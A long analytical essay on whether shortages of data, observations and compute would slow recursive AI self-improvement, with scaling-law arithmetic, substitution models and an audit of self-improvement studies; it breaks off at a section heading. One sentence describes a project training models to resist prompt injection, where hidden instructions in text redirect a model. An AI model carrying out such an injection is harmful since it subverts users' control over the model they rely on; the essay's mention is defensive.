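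DeepSeek's 32 trillion tokens are about a ninth of the 300 trillion, which includes the two- to fivefold allowance for repetition. The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* reports that the two V4 models were trained on 32 and 33 trillion tokens, so they went through the set roughly once. It is therefore better to compare the set with the stock before that allowance, which is 60 to 150 trillion distinct tokens. DeepSeek's set would be between a fifth and a half of that. If training sets grew 1.9-fold a year from there, they would match the stock in about one to two and a half years, or about three and a half with the allowance. Epoch AI's forecast looks reasonable so far in either case.

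Token counts are becoming a worse measure of how much human writing a model was trained on. The training data for *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models from November, includes 5.29 terabytes of web and question-answering text, plus about 16 terabytes of reasoning, rewritten text, games and synthesised tasks. Some of DeepSeek's 32 trillion tokens may not be human writing either, although its developers filter out mass-produced machine text to reduce the risk of model collapse.

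A shortage can also slow progress long before the text runs out. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) accepts that limits on the quantity and quality of text are already somewhat reducing the gains from larger pretraining runs. According to the paper, progress kept its overall pace in 2025 because reinforcement learning made up the difference.

Website owners are also withdrawing some of the available data. They can post a file asking crawlers to stay away, or set their servers to refuse crawlers' requests. Publishers have a reason to do this if AI companies take their articles and send few readers back. *The Data Wall* (2026), an anonymous web page, reports that Anthropic's crawler fetched 38,000 pages for every visitor it referred. It also reports that growth in AI crawling slowed from 32% in April 2025 to 4% in July as more publishers blocked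 crawlers. The page misstates Epoch AI's forecast, so its other figures may also be unreliable.

Under the scaling law, losing a random quarter of all text would raise the data term by only 9% to 11%. But the losses are unlikely to be random. Publishers who pay writers have the most reason to block crawlers, and a block doesn't remove copies a crawler has already made. The missing text would therefore be mostly recent, edited writing. An agent that looks things up while it works would run into the same blocks.

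### Getting more out of the same text

The most direct way to stretch a limited stock is to train on it more than once. As *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) recounts, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that up to four passes over the same text were almost as good as new text. After that, the benefit of further passes fell quickly. In the simplest version of their rule, each pass is worth a fixed fraction δ (delta) of the pass before, so endless passes over *n* tokens are worth

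$$n + n\delta + n\delta^2 + \dots = \frac{n}{1-\delta}$$

With δ = 0.9, for example, four passes are worth 3.4 times the text and endless passes are worth ten times.

Later experiments were less encouraging. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) found that the loss rises after too many passes, whereas the rule predicts that it levels off. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) found that doubling the number of repeats more than doubles the damage, and that the damage is worse for larger models and smaller stocks of text. According to *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), which extrapolates from its own scaling law, four passes are right only for models of about 3 billion weights trained near Hoffmann and colleagues' recommended ratio. The best number of passes, by its estimate, falls as models grow and as they train on more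 tokens per weight.

The largest models are far bigger than that, and developers often train them on more tokens per weight. The two- to fivefold allowance in the 300 trillion estimate is therefore probably too large for them, and 60 to 150 trillion tokens is closer to what they can use.

Repetition works better for small, specialised sets. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that, with the same compute, training repeatedly on a few long worked solutions gave better results than training once on many. A system that chooses its own material can therefore gain more from a few thousand excellent examples than their number suggests.

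Researchers have also looked for ways to get more out of each token when compute is plentiful. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) combined repeated passes over the data with larger models and strong regularisation, which discourages a model from memorising its training text. It also trained several models separately and combined their predictions. With 200 million tokens, the best combination of these methods reached a loss that the baseline would need 5.17 times as much data to match. A single model an eighth the size of the group, trained to imitate it, kept 83% of the benefit of combining predictions.

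Their scaling laws predict that the saving persists with more data, but 200 million tokens is 75,000 times less than 15 trillion, so this is a very long extrapolation. Even if it holds, a fivefold saving would offset only about two and a half years of growth at 1.9-fold a year. One such discovery would postpone the shortage, but an accelerating research loop would have to supply a series of them to avoid it.

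### Data that people would have to provide

More web text would do little to fill some of the gaps in what a model learns. Forethought distinguishes between needing more examples of a familiar kind (quantity), better demonstrations of the same skills (quality), and demonstrations of skills that the data doesn't show at all (coverage). For instance, the web has many finished financial models but few step-by-step records of analysts building them.

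Companies hold many such records. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data* argues that AI developers have used up the easy public text but not private data. OpenMined has an interest in this conclusion because it promotes access to private data, but the basic point is hard to dispute. DeepSeek says it already pretrains partly on data licensed from third parties. But Villalobos and colleagues doubted that developers would use private data such as instant messages at scale, because of legal problems and because the data are split among rival platforms.

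A company also has a good commercial reason to refuse. If its records train a model that everyone can use, its competitors benefit from its experience. Forethought expects AI companies to overcome this by paying very high prices, possibly in their own shares, or by training a separate model that only the company supplying the data can use. The second arrangement seems easier to agree on, but each model then learns from one firm instead of a whole industry.

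Developers can also build simulated workplaces as training environments. Some start from existing software and reward an AI model for reproducing it. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, estimates that AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, compared with tens of billions on compute.

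Money doesn't immediately produce experts, though. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds environments for several leading developers, told Transformer that expertise is the main constraint. One Trajectory Labs project trains models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. Designing the attacks takes specialists, few good ones are available, and McIntyre warns that anyone who rushes the work will "just produce slop".

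### Observations that arrive at the world's pace

More compute can speed up checking proofs and programs, but not the effects of a drug, the reaction of a market or the outcome of a ten-year project. Transformer notes that an AI system might have to wait 60 years to learn which medicines slow ageing. Self-driving cars are a milder example. Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor point out that the cars' developers followed a path similar to AlphaZero's self-play, but took decades instead of hours because each round of learning had to be safe on real roads.

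A simple model shows what this does to growth. Suppose that every doubling of a system's capability requires both research and *m* new observations, and that the world supplies *O* observations a year. If research alone would allow *R* doublings a year, then

$$\text{doublings per year} = \min\left(R,\ \frac{O}{m}\right)$$

Suppose *R* follows the accelerating example from the last section, in which the first doubling takes 12 months. Suppose also that the observations allow at most three doublings a year at the start, or one every four months. The outcome then depends on how *m* changes as the system improves.

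| Observations needed per doubling | Time to a thousandfold gain | Further time to a millionfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on observations | 70 months | 17 months |
| Fall by 5% each time | 70 months | 20 months |
| Stay the same | 70 months | 40 months |
| Rise by 10% each time | 86 months | 165 months |

Growth keeps accelerating only if better research keeps reducing the number of observations a system needs. If that number falls by 5% with each doubling, growth accelerates even though the supply of observations is fixed. If it stays the same, growth settles at one doubling every four months, which is still rapid but no longer an explosion. If it rises, growth slows down.

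In the third row, the limit has no effect for the first eight doublings, which take more than five years. Anyone who measured progress during that time would see the same acceleration as in a process with no limit. Past acceleration is therefore weak evidence that observations won't become a bottleneck later.

The model overstates the slowdown in one way, because it assumes that research can't replace observations. A good simulation of a chemical reaction, for example, can replace some laboratory work. If the growth rate were instead *R* multiplied by some power of *O*, a fixed *O* would slow every doubling by the same factor, and growth would still accelerate. The model understates the slowdown in another way, because it ignores the time observations take. A thousand five-year drug trials can run at once, but the first results still take five years.

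AI research falls mostly on the favourable side of this divide. Its experiments run on the company's own computers, and as Forethought points out, researchers can reuse the same training data in each experiment. So a fixed inflow of observations is much more likely to hold back medicine or business than the search for better learning algorithms. But an AI company also has to obtain chips, run enormous computing clusters and plan projects that last for years, and it can learn from that work only as fast as events in the real world unfold.

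### Is data the main limit?

According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Matthew Barnett thinks "data and compute bottlenecks" stand in the way of recursive self-improvement. Barnett co-authored the refitted scaling law and co-founded the environment builder Mechanize, which sells training data and so would benefit from a shortage. Tom Reed, formerly a researcher at the governance institute GovAI, makes a more detailed case in Transformer. He argues that AI research takes many skills that people learn through experience, such as judging which experiments are worth running and coordinating dozens of projects. Much of this knowledge exists only in people's heads, and some of it depends on studies that nobody has run, so a model can't acquire it by learning more from each existing example.

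Reed imagines every employee of the chip manufacturer TSMC wearing a camera, narrating the job and answering the AI's questions. Even then, Reed expects that collecting enough recordings would take months, that the first attempt to learn from them would fail, and that such delays would lengthen the takeoff by several years. Patel similarly expects models to need huge numbers of expert demonstrations in every field. Sceptics add that synthetic data can't replace the missing data, because a model can't accurately simulate a messy workplace it doesn't understand, and it won't understand the workplace until it has real data from it.

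Forethought replies by distinguishing a trained model from the algorithm that trained it. AlphaZero's chess network can't play Go, but the same learning algorithm mastered both games. AI researchers could therefore develop a more efficient learning algorithm on digital tasks, test it on different digital tasks and a few real ones, and keep the version that transfers best. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice, which shows that such efficiency is possible. With an algorithm that efficient, the data needed for each job would be manageable. A thousand people recording their work for four months would produce more than 300 years of experience.

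The comparison with driving slightly overstates the optimists' case, because the teenager has already spent about sixteen years learning how objects and people move. Still, that is a tiny amount of experience compared with a language model's training set, and nothing suggests that human brains are the limit on how efficiently a system can learn. The argument is weakest on timing, because it assumes an AI that can already do excellent research. Forethought accepts that a lack of data could significantly delay the arrival of such an AI. Reed's objection is mostly about the period before it arrives, so the two positions are closer than they first appear.

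Forethought identifies two obstacles to the explosion itself. First, developers have so far improved data largely by extracting what the best human experts know. To go beyond that level, AI systems would have to create better examples than any that exist, which takes more work and compute. Second, there would be no existing literature on new ideas. Current models understand the design of language models from millions of tutorials, discussions and programs, but none of these would exist for a method that an AI invented last week.

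Forethought expects both obstacles to slow progress but not stop it from accelerating, because they make every step harder by about the same amount. The arithmetic is right, since if each doubling in the last section's example took 50% longer, the whole series would take 139 months instead of 93, but each doubling would still be shorter than the one before. However, if the handicap grew by 15% with every doubling, it would cancel the acceleration.

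The missing literature is plausibly a constant handicap, since every new method starts without one. The quality of examples is less plausibly constant, because harder problems need more accurate checkers, so good examples could get harder to create at each step. Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of the explosion. That guess is reasonable, but it depends on an assumption that nobody has tested above the human level.

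Anthropic also raises the possibility that no amount of data and compute will produce the judgement of a great researcher. Progress would then stall until someone found a new design for AI models. The company thinks this is unlikely because every ability it can measure has kept improving so far.

### How much software progress was really better data?

Forethought also argues that an explosion wouldn't need ever more data, since software progress means getting the same capability from less compute and less data. But estimates of software progress often include the effect of better training text. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, for instance, found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If much of that improvement came from filtering the web more carefully, it depended on a stock of text that people had already written.

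An experiment published on Patel's website, *pretraining progress is mostly data*, was designed to measure the effects of data and model design separately. The researchers took a typical model design and a typical public data set from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on different combinations, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. Switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data cut the compute needed for the same score 12-fold, while switching from the 2019 design to the 2025 design cut it 3.7-fold.

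Multiplied together, these figures would make a 44-fold saving, but the researchers measured a joint improvement of 1.57-fold a year, or only about 15-fold over six years, so the figures don't divide the total neatly. They also point out that small models have little capacity to spare for low-quality data and so benefit more from clean data than large ones, while many advances in design matter mainly because they make very large training runs possible. The experiment is good evidence that data contributed a lot to small models, but weak evidence about how much it contributed at the frontier.

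Two other estimates support this. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* estimates that better core learning algorithms have probably produced less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30% a year. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues from experience in the field that better data matters far more than most improvements in algorithms. Both are informed judgements rather than controlled measurements.

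If much of past software progress came from data, the case for an explosion would be more fragile, because the estimates of *r* extrapolate from earlier software gains. Suppose *r* is 1.2, Forethought's middle value, and two thirds of the gains came from data. If the gains from data slowed by a quarter, total software progress would fall by a sixth and *r* would drop to 1, the point at which growth stops accelerating.

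Improvements in data could also speed up. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt notes that many past improvements came from work that automated researchers could do well, such as training small models on different selections of text and comparing the results. But most of the data sets in the experiment on Patel's website were selections from the same crawl of the web, and the gains from selecting from it again are limited.

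## Would a shortage of computing power slow the loop?

A system that runs short of good text can write its own, search harder for what remains, or practise on tasks with checkable answers. All three take compute, so a data shortage partly turns into a need for more compute. Chips were already scarce in 2026. According to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), the largest cloud companies expected to spend nearly $700 billion on AI that year, but even this did not buy enough compute to meet demand.

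### What a laboratory does with its compute

The most familiar use of compute is training the final model, the one a company releases or uses. Researchers also use compute to test which ideas help, by training smaller models or changing one part of a large one. A third use is generating and checking synthetic data. In reinforcement learning, training and data generation happen together because the model learns from attempts it has just made.

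Any AI researchers also need compute to run. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats this compute as a separate input to allow for the possibility that a shortage of any one kind of compute holds back progress. The same chips can usually do all these jobs, so using a chip to run an AI researcher leaves one fewer for experiments.

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress, projected that the leading AI company would use 35% of its compute in 2027 for experiments, 20% for synthetic data and about 20% for training runs. Running the AI researchers would take only 5–10%, much less than the experiments.

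### What a usable example costs

A model needs roughly 2 arithmetic operations per weight to write a token, compared with 6 to train on one. If *N* is the number of weights, *p* the share of attempts that succeed, and *c* the cost of checking an attempt relative to writing it, then

$$\text{compute per usable token} \approx \frac{2N(1+c)}{p}$$

Suppose a model with 100 billion weights needs 10 trillion tokens of correct solutions, a little under a third the size of DeepSeek's training set. A program can check an answer with almost no compute (*c* = 0). Using a second model of the same size, which solves each problem itself before judging the answer, doubles the compute (*c* = 1). The table gives compute in units of 10²⁵ operations, assuming that either checker is perfect.

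| Success rate | Attempts per usable solution | Generating and checking, with a program | Generating and checking, with a second model | Training on the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 1 | 2 | 0.6 |
| 5% | 20 | 4 | 8 | 0.6 |
| 1% | 100 | 20 | 40 | 0.6 |

At a success rate of 20%, producing the data takes somewhat more compute than training on it. At 1%, it takes 33 times as much compute as training if a program checks the output, and 67 times as much if a second model does. In practice, the ratios could be higher because chips work less efficiently when a model writes one token at a time. They could also be lower, since a smaller model can do some of the writing, a system can abandon hopeless attempts early, and reinforcement learning gets some information from failures. Epoch AI notes that generating synthetic data can take significant compute, which regulators' definitions of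 training compute often leave out.

The computing power needed for each correct solution also changes as the model improves. The model solves old problems more often but learns less from them, so it has to move on to harder ones. If it always practises on problems it solves one time in 20, the number of attempts per solution stays the same, but harder problems usually need longer solutions. An agent working on a task that would take a person several days might write millions of tokens and get a single pass or fail at the end.

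Choosing existing data can be expensive too, as the influence method LESS showed, and so can testing self-written study notes as SEAL does.

### Can more researchers make up for too few experiments?

The growth equation for an intelligence explosion has researchers as its only input. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a fuller version, in which researchers think of ideas and write the code to test them, and compute runs the tests. Neither input is much use alone, because progress requires both ideas and tests of them.

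Economists often describe such a combination with a constant-elasticity production function:

$$F = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

*F* is effective research effort, *K* is compute for experiments and *L* is research labour, human or AI, all measured as multiples of their present levels. The weight γ (gamma) sets the relative importance of compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is zero, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like pilots and single-seat aircraft. When it is below 1, the scarcer input limits effort no matter how much the other grows. When it is above 1, increasing either input alone can raise effort without limit.

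Take equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5. The exponents become −1, and the formula reduces to

$$F = \frac{1}{\frac{0.5}{K} + \frac{0.5}{L}}$$

With compute fixed at 1, raising labour a thousandfold brings effort to 1/(0.5 + 0.0005), or just under 2, which is the limit no matter how much labour is added.

At an elasticity of exactly 1, the formula becomes a product of powers. Tadepalli uses a version from Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. The same thousandfold rise in labour then makes progress about 45 times faster.

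| Increase in labour, compute fixed | Elasticity 0.5 | Labour^0.55 × compute^0.45 | Elasticity 2, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 10-fold | 1.8 | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| 1,000-fold | 2.0 | 45 | 266 |

The top row helps explain why this disagreement has lasted. Doubling its researchers' productivity would benefit a laboratory almost equally under any of these assumptions, even though the assumptions lead to completely different results for a laboratory with millions of AI researchers.

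METR (2026) guesses that overall research and development would double in speed if researchers became about 3.5 times as productive. Greenblatt's exponents give the same answer, since 3.5^0.55 is 1.99, but METR's figure is a guess, so the agreement isn't independent support for the exponents. At an elasticity of 0.5, the same productivity gain would speed up research and development only 1.6-fold.

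Human labour can also be the scarce input. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) works out the limit when AI can do a share α (alpha) of research tasks, people have to do the rest, and compute is unlimited. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, research capacity then can't exceed the human workforce multiplied by

$$\frac{1}{(1-\alpha)^{1/(1-\sigma)}}$$

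Here σ measures how well one task can substitute for another. With nine-tenths of tasks automated, the limit is 10 if every task is indispensable (σ = 0), the same result as in Thorstad's bottleneck argument, and 100 if σ = 0.5. This limit disappears once AI can do every task, but a limit due to compute remains.

### The same data, opposite conclusions

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the elasticity at AI companies using figures on staff, wages, compute and compute prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The dataset has 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

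They first worked out what a software-only explosion, with the amount of hardware fixed, would require. In the notation of the growth equation, where λ accounts for duplicated work and β for ideas getting harder to find:

- If σ is above 1, λ has to exceed β, which is the familiar condition that *r* exceeds 1.
- If σ equals 1, λ multiplied by labour's share has to exceed β. With a share of 0.55, *r* has to exceed about 1.8.
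- If σ is below 1, β has to be negative, so ideas would have to get easier to find as software improved.

Whitfill and Wu consider the last condition fairly implausible, because it would let a constant number of human researchers cause an explosion without help from AI. The 1.8 applies to estimates of *r* made while labour and compute were growing together, but not to estimates that already allow for fixed compute.

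One estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, comes from how companies responded to prices. Compute became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages over the decade. If companies responded by greatly increasing compute per researcher, the two inputs are probably good substitutes. The estimate was 2.58, which leaves an intelligence explosion possible.

But larger frontier models may also need larger experiments. In their second version, Whitfill and Wu therefore replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its best model. They estimated an elasticity of −0.10. Their economic model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would make extra labour almost useless without more experiments.

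An invented example shows how both results can come from one history. Suppose compute becomes 10 times cheaper, wages stay the same, and companies use 400 times as much research compute per researcher. Companies then seem to be readily substituting compute for labor. Now suppose the frontier training run has also grown 400-fold. Each researcher still gets the same number of frontier experiments, but each one costs 40 times as much. Because companies keep paying for these experiments at the higher price, they don't seem to have found a substitute for them.

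Neither estimate is very solid. For lack of better data, Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption makes the number of frontier experiments nearly constant, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently, which is below 1 but too close to 1 to rule out a true value on either side. They describe the results of this check as qualitatively similar, but whether a compute shortage would slow the loop depends on whether the true value is above or below 1.

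More data of this kind might not help much, because the companies' spending also reflected a surge in investment and a race to train larger models. A company could learn more by randomly giving some research teams several times as much compute as others and measuring how much more they discover.

### Ways around a fixed supply of chips

Davidson and others who take a software explosion seriously think that AI systems doing research could work faster than people and also run smaller experiments, choose them better, or find algorithms that reduce the computing power each one needs.

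Running smaller experiments could save the most compute. If researchers can learn what they need from a model trained with a thousandth of the frontier's compute, they can run a thousand tests with the compute needed for one full-scale run. Whitfill and Wu include this saving in their model, but a fixed saving doesn't change whether an explosion occurs, because it multiplies the number of experiments only once. To avoid the bottleneck permanently, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating from smaller and smaller runs, and at some point a model is too small to show the effect being tested.

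Choosing experiments better can also increase progress only so much. Suppose one experiment in 20 leads to an improvement. A researcher with better judgement might raise this to one in five, and so make four times as much progress with the same compute. But even perfect judgement would give at most 20 times as much progress, unless the improvements were also larger. A twentyfold gain would be enough for dramatic progress, but not for progress that keeps accelerating.

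More efficient algorithms reduce the computing power a given experiment needs. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent that searches for better algorithms, found changes that cut the training time of language models by 1%. Larger reductions would let a laboratory run more experiments at any fixed level of capability. But Whitfill and Wu point out that the laboratory couldn't run more experiments at the frontier, because the same improvements would also make the frontier model more capable for the same compute. Better algorithms would therefore ease a shortage of computing power only if researchers could keep learning useful things from models that have fallen behind the frontier.

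### Do findings from small models hold for large ones?

Small training runs have sometimes predicted the results of large ones very well. Chinchilla's successful design, for example, came from a scaling law fitted mostly to much smaller models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls pretraining loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

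Small runs have a weaker record at identifying which new idea is best. In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude agents worked on how a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. Results were scored on a scale from 0%, the weak supervisor's own performance, to 100%, the performance of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute, but their result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

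AutoData's selection programs and the four-pass rule for repeating text fit this pattern, since both looked better in small models than in larger ones.

Some methods barely help until a model is large. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented figures for "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the model for each token. It might be 1.1 times as efficient as a standard design in a run of 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. Anyone who tested it only in the smaller run might discard it. Epoch AI suggests that a few such changes, together with better data, could account for much of the measured progress in efficiency.

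This also affects estimates of *r*. In the past, a method discovered at one model size soon became more valuable because companies trained larger models. If compute stopped growing, the method's value would stay where it started. Past efficiency gains therefore overstate what the same discoveries would be worth during a software-only explosion.

Davidson thinks the overstatement is small. In his example, a company uses 10²⁵ operations for its best model in 2025 and 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Matching the 2026 model with the 2025 algorithms would have taken 10²⁶ operations, so the 2026 algorithms look 3.3 times as efficient. Comparing both sets of algorithms at 10²⁵ operations might reduce this to 2.5.

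That correction still cuts the gain by about a quarter, from 1.74 doublings to 1.32, and would lower an *r* of 1.2 to 0.9. Davidson's stronger point is that companies probably measure progress every few months, so compute has less time to grow between measurements and the correction is smaller. These figures are made up, and the companies that could supply real ones haven't published them.

### What has driven recent progress?

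For most of AI's history, computing power seems to have been the main constraint. MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* points out that many of the field's founding ideas date from the 1950s and 1960s, when there weren't enough resources to make them work.

Kaplan's article, published on 4 December 2026, instead attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to algorithmic progress and reports that outsiders have typically overestimated how much compute went into Claude models. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. A reply to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform* points out that, because the claim covers only "most" models, the largest may have used more.

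Some of the gains came after pretraining. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining loss than its reasoning model o3, yet scored 137 to o3's 149. The companies measure loss on different text and ran the tests under different settings, so only large differences are meaningful. Still, a model can clearly improve a lot without getting better at predicting text. Reinforcement learning also takes computing power, however, because the model has to generate the attempts it learns from.

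Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, concludes that progress could speed up even if training runs hardly grow, because AI is taking over more of the research on algorithms. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) also reports his view that compute remains an important basis for research. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource".

These statements are compatible because a final training run uses only a small part of a company's research compute. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, a run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $140 million. Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion. Most of it went to research and development, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). Five such runs would have cost less than a sixth of the research share.

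The rest presumably went to smaller training runs, experiments and data. So Kaplan's figures are good evidence that a company can make rapid progress without enormous final training runs, but weak evidence that it could do so without a growing supply of compute for research. Tadepalli makes this argument about Anthropic's recent acceleration, whose causes are disputed.

Estimates of efficiency growth also vary widely. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate about sixfold growth a year, twice the threefold figure from Genewein and colleagues. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates about 3.5-fold. Over three years, threefold annual growth compounds to a 27-fold gain, and sixfold growth to a 216-fold gain. Epoch AI warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by almost a factor of ten.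 All of these gains came while companies were rapidly buying more chips, so the estimates may not hold during a shortage.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. More compute, better data and better algorithms all reduce loss, so these figures don't show how much each contributed. Tests of the models' capabilities didn't show an equivalent acceleration.

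### How chips and power would limit the loop

A loop that begins in software needs no new chip factories at first, because better algorithms get more work out of existing chips and a company can move chips from serving customers to research. But serving customers accounts for less than a third of Anthropic's spending on compute. If the rest already goes to research, moving all the customer compute there would increase research compute by less than half.

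The next source of computing power is chips that others own. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips at the end of 2025. This was 10–15% of the world's AI compute, so buying or renting every AI chip on Earth would have given OpenAI 7 to 10 times as much. Under Greenblatt's exponents, ten times the compute for experiments makes progress 2.8 times faster.

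After that, getting more computing power requires building it. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts Anthropic's compute spending at almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $40 billion a year. Two more years of fourfold annual growth would bring it to $640 billion, close to what the largest cloud companies together expected to spend in 2026. That growth can't continue for long unless the whole industry expands enormously, and Epoch AI thinks producing compute much faster would require dramatic economic changes.

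There is no sign that a shortage of computing power is about to stop anyone. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. Anthropic lists chip manufacturing, the expansion of the electricity grid and the speed of connections between chips as possible constraints, but it doesn't expect progress to stall.

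The electricity needed could become a large obstacle. At a little over a kilowatt per chip, including cooling, 1.7 million H100s need about 2 gigawatts, the output of two large nuclear reactors. With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, a thousandfold increase in research effort takes at least 500 times as much compute, even with unlimited AI researchers. Running 500 times as many H100s would take about 1,000 gigawatts, roughly three-quarters of the generating capacity of the United States. More efficient chips would reduce this, but factories have to produce them first, and a new chip factory or power station takes years to build.

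The effect on the loop again depends on how easily labour can substitute for compute. The next table assumes that AI does all the research and uses λ = 1 and β = 0.8, values that make growth accelerate when research needs only labour. The company's compute either stays fixed or doubles every year. The entries describe long-run growth, after any initial speed-up.

| | Compute fixed | Compute doubles every year |
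|---|---|---|
| Elasticity 0.5, equal weights | Each software doubling takes 74% longer than the last | 1.25 software doublings a year |
| Labour^0.55 × compute^0.45 | Each takes 19% longer | 4 a year |
| Labour alone is enough | Each takes 13% less time | Growth keeps accelerating |

In the middle row, software growth that would otherwise explode slows down if the supply of chips is fixed. If the supply keeps growing, software settles at four doublings for every doubling of compute. With compute doubling every year, that is a 16-fold gain each year, faster than any of the estimates above. Software growth can't accelerate further unless compute growth does. If compute doubled every two years instead, the growth rate of software would also halve. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* reports a similar result from its own model, in which halving the growth rate of compute halves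 the growth rate of the time horizon.

A deliberate limit on compute would have a similar effect. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that limiting companies to using 15% of their compute to make models more capable, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. Their example company starts out using 64% of its compute this way. Under Greenblatt's exponents, cutting the share of compute used for experiments from 64% to 15% would roughly halve the pace of software progress.

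## Is recursive self-improvement already happening?

Recursive self-improvement is clearly happening under Genewein and colleagues' loose definition, in which AI contributes to its own development in a repeating cycle. Claude, for example, writes most of the code that Anthropic uses to develop Claude. But it is not yet happening under Anthropic's strict definition, in which an AI designs its own successor without people. Most of the interesting evidence falls between these definitions and concerns whether AI's help makes the next round of improvement faster, and whether this effect grows.

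### How often do researchers test the improver?

In their auditing study, Chen and colleagues froze the results of a preprint search in October 2026 and coded the full text of all 114 studies that qualified. Ninety of these studies describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. For each study, the team recorded the claims, the signal that guided the system's choices, the tasks and grader used to measure the result, and whether its researchers repeated the whole process.

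Of the 90 studies, 60% tested the final system on tasks that had not influenced any choice during development. Only 22% reran the full process at least twice and tested the results. When a person independently coded a random sample, with a third reader settling disagreements, the figures were lower, at 45% and 14%. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but repeated runs are rare by either count.

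Twenty-six studies claimed a better improver. Of these, 23 reported a related comparison, usually with a favourable result, but only 4 ran the swap test, in which an earlier and a later improver start from the same system with the same budget. Weaker comparisons can mislead, as an example with invented scores shows. A chemistry model's score rises from 40% to 62% over five rounds, during which the system also rewrites its improver. The researchers then run both the old and the new improver for one round from the 40% model and one round from the 62% model.

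| Starting model | After one round with the original improver | After one round with the revised improver |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, 40% | 55% | 60% |
| Model after five rounds, 62% | 63% | 65% |

The revised improver does better than the original from both starting points, even though the gain per round in this run fell from 15 points in the first round to 3 in the sixth. The gains shrank because the easy mistakes had run out.

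A common-sense alternative is to run the whole process twice, once with an improver that can change and once with a frozen one. This shows whether letting the improver change helped over the full run. But after one round the two improvers are working on different models, and a lucky find early in one run can make its improver look better than it is. Both runs also need the same budget, because an improver that tries twenty changes will usually beat an equally good one that tries ten.

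Luck can also distort the swap test. Suppose identical runs vary with a standard deviation of 3 points. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of 3 × √2, or about 4.2 points, so the five-point gap in the top row could easily be chance. With ten runs of each improver, the standard deviation of the difference between their averages falls to 1.3 points, and a five-point gap would be convincing. This takes ten times the compute, which is probably one reason so few researchers repeat their runs this way.

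Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in 20 well-known earlier works. Some of the other 22 improvers may really be better, since a missing test isn't a negative result. But the research literature offers very little direct evidence that systems get better at improving themselves, which is what makes self-improvement recursive.

### A model trained to improve other models

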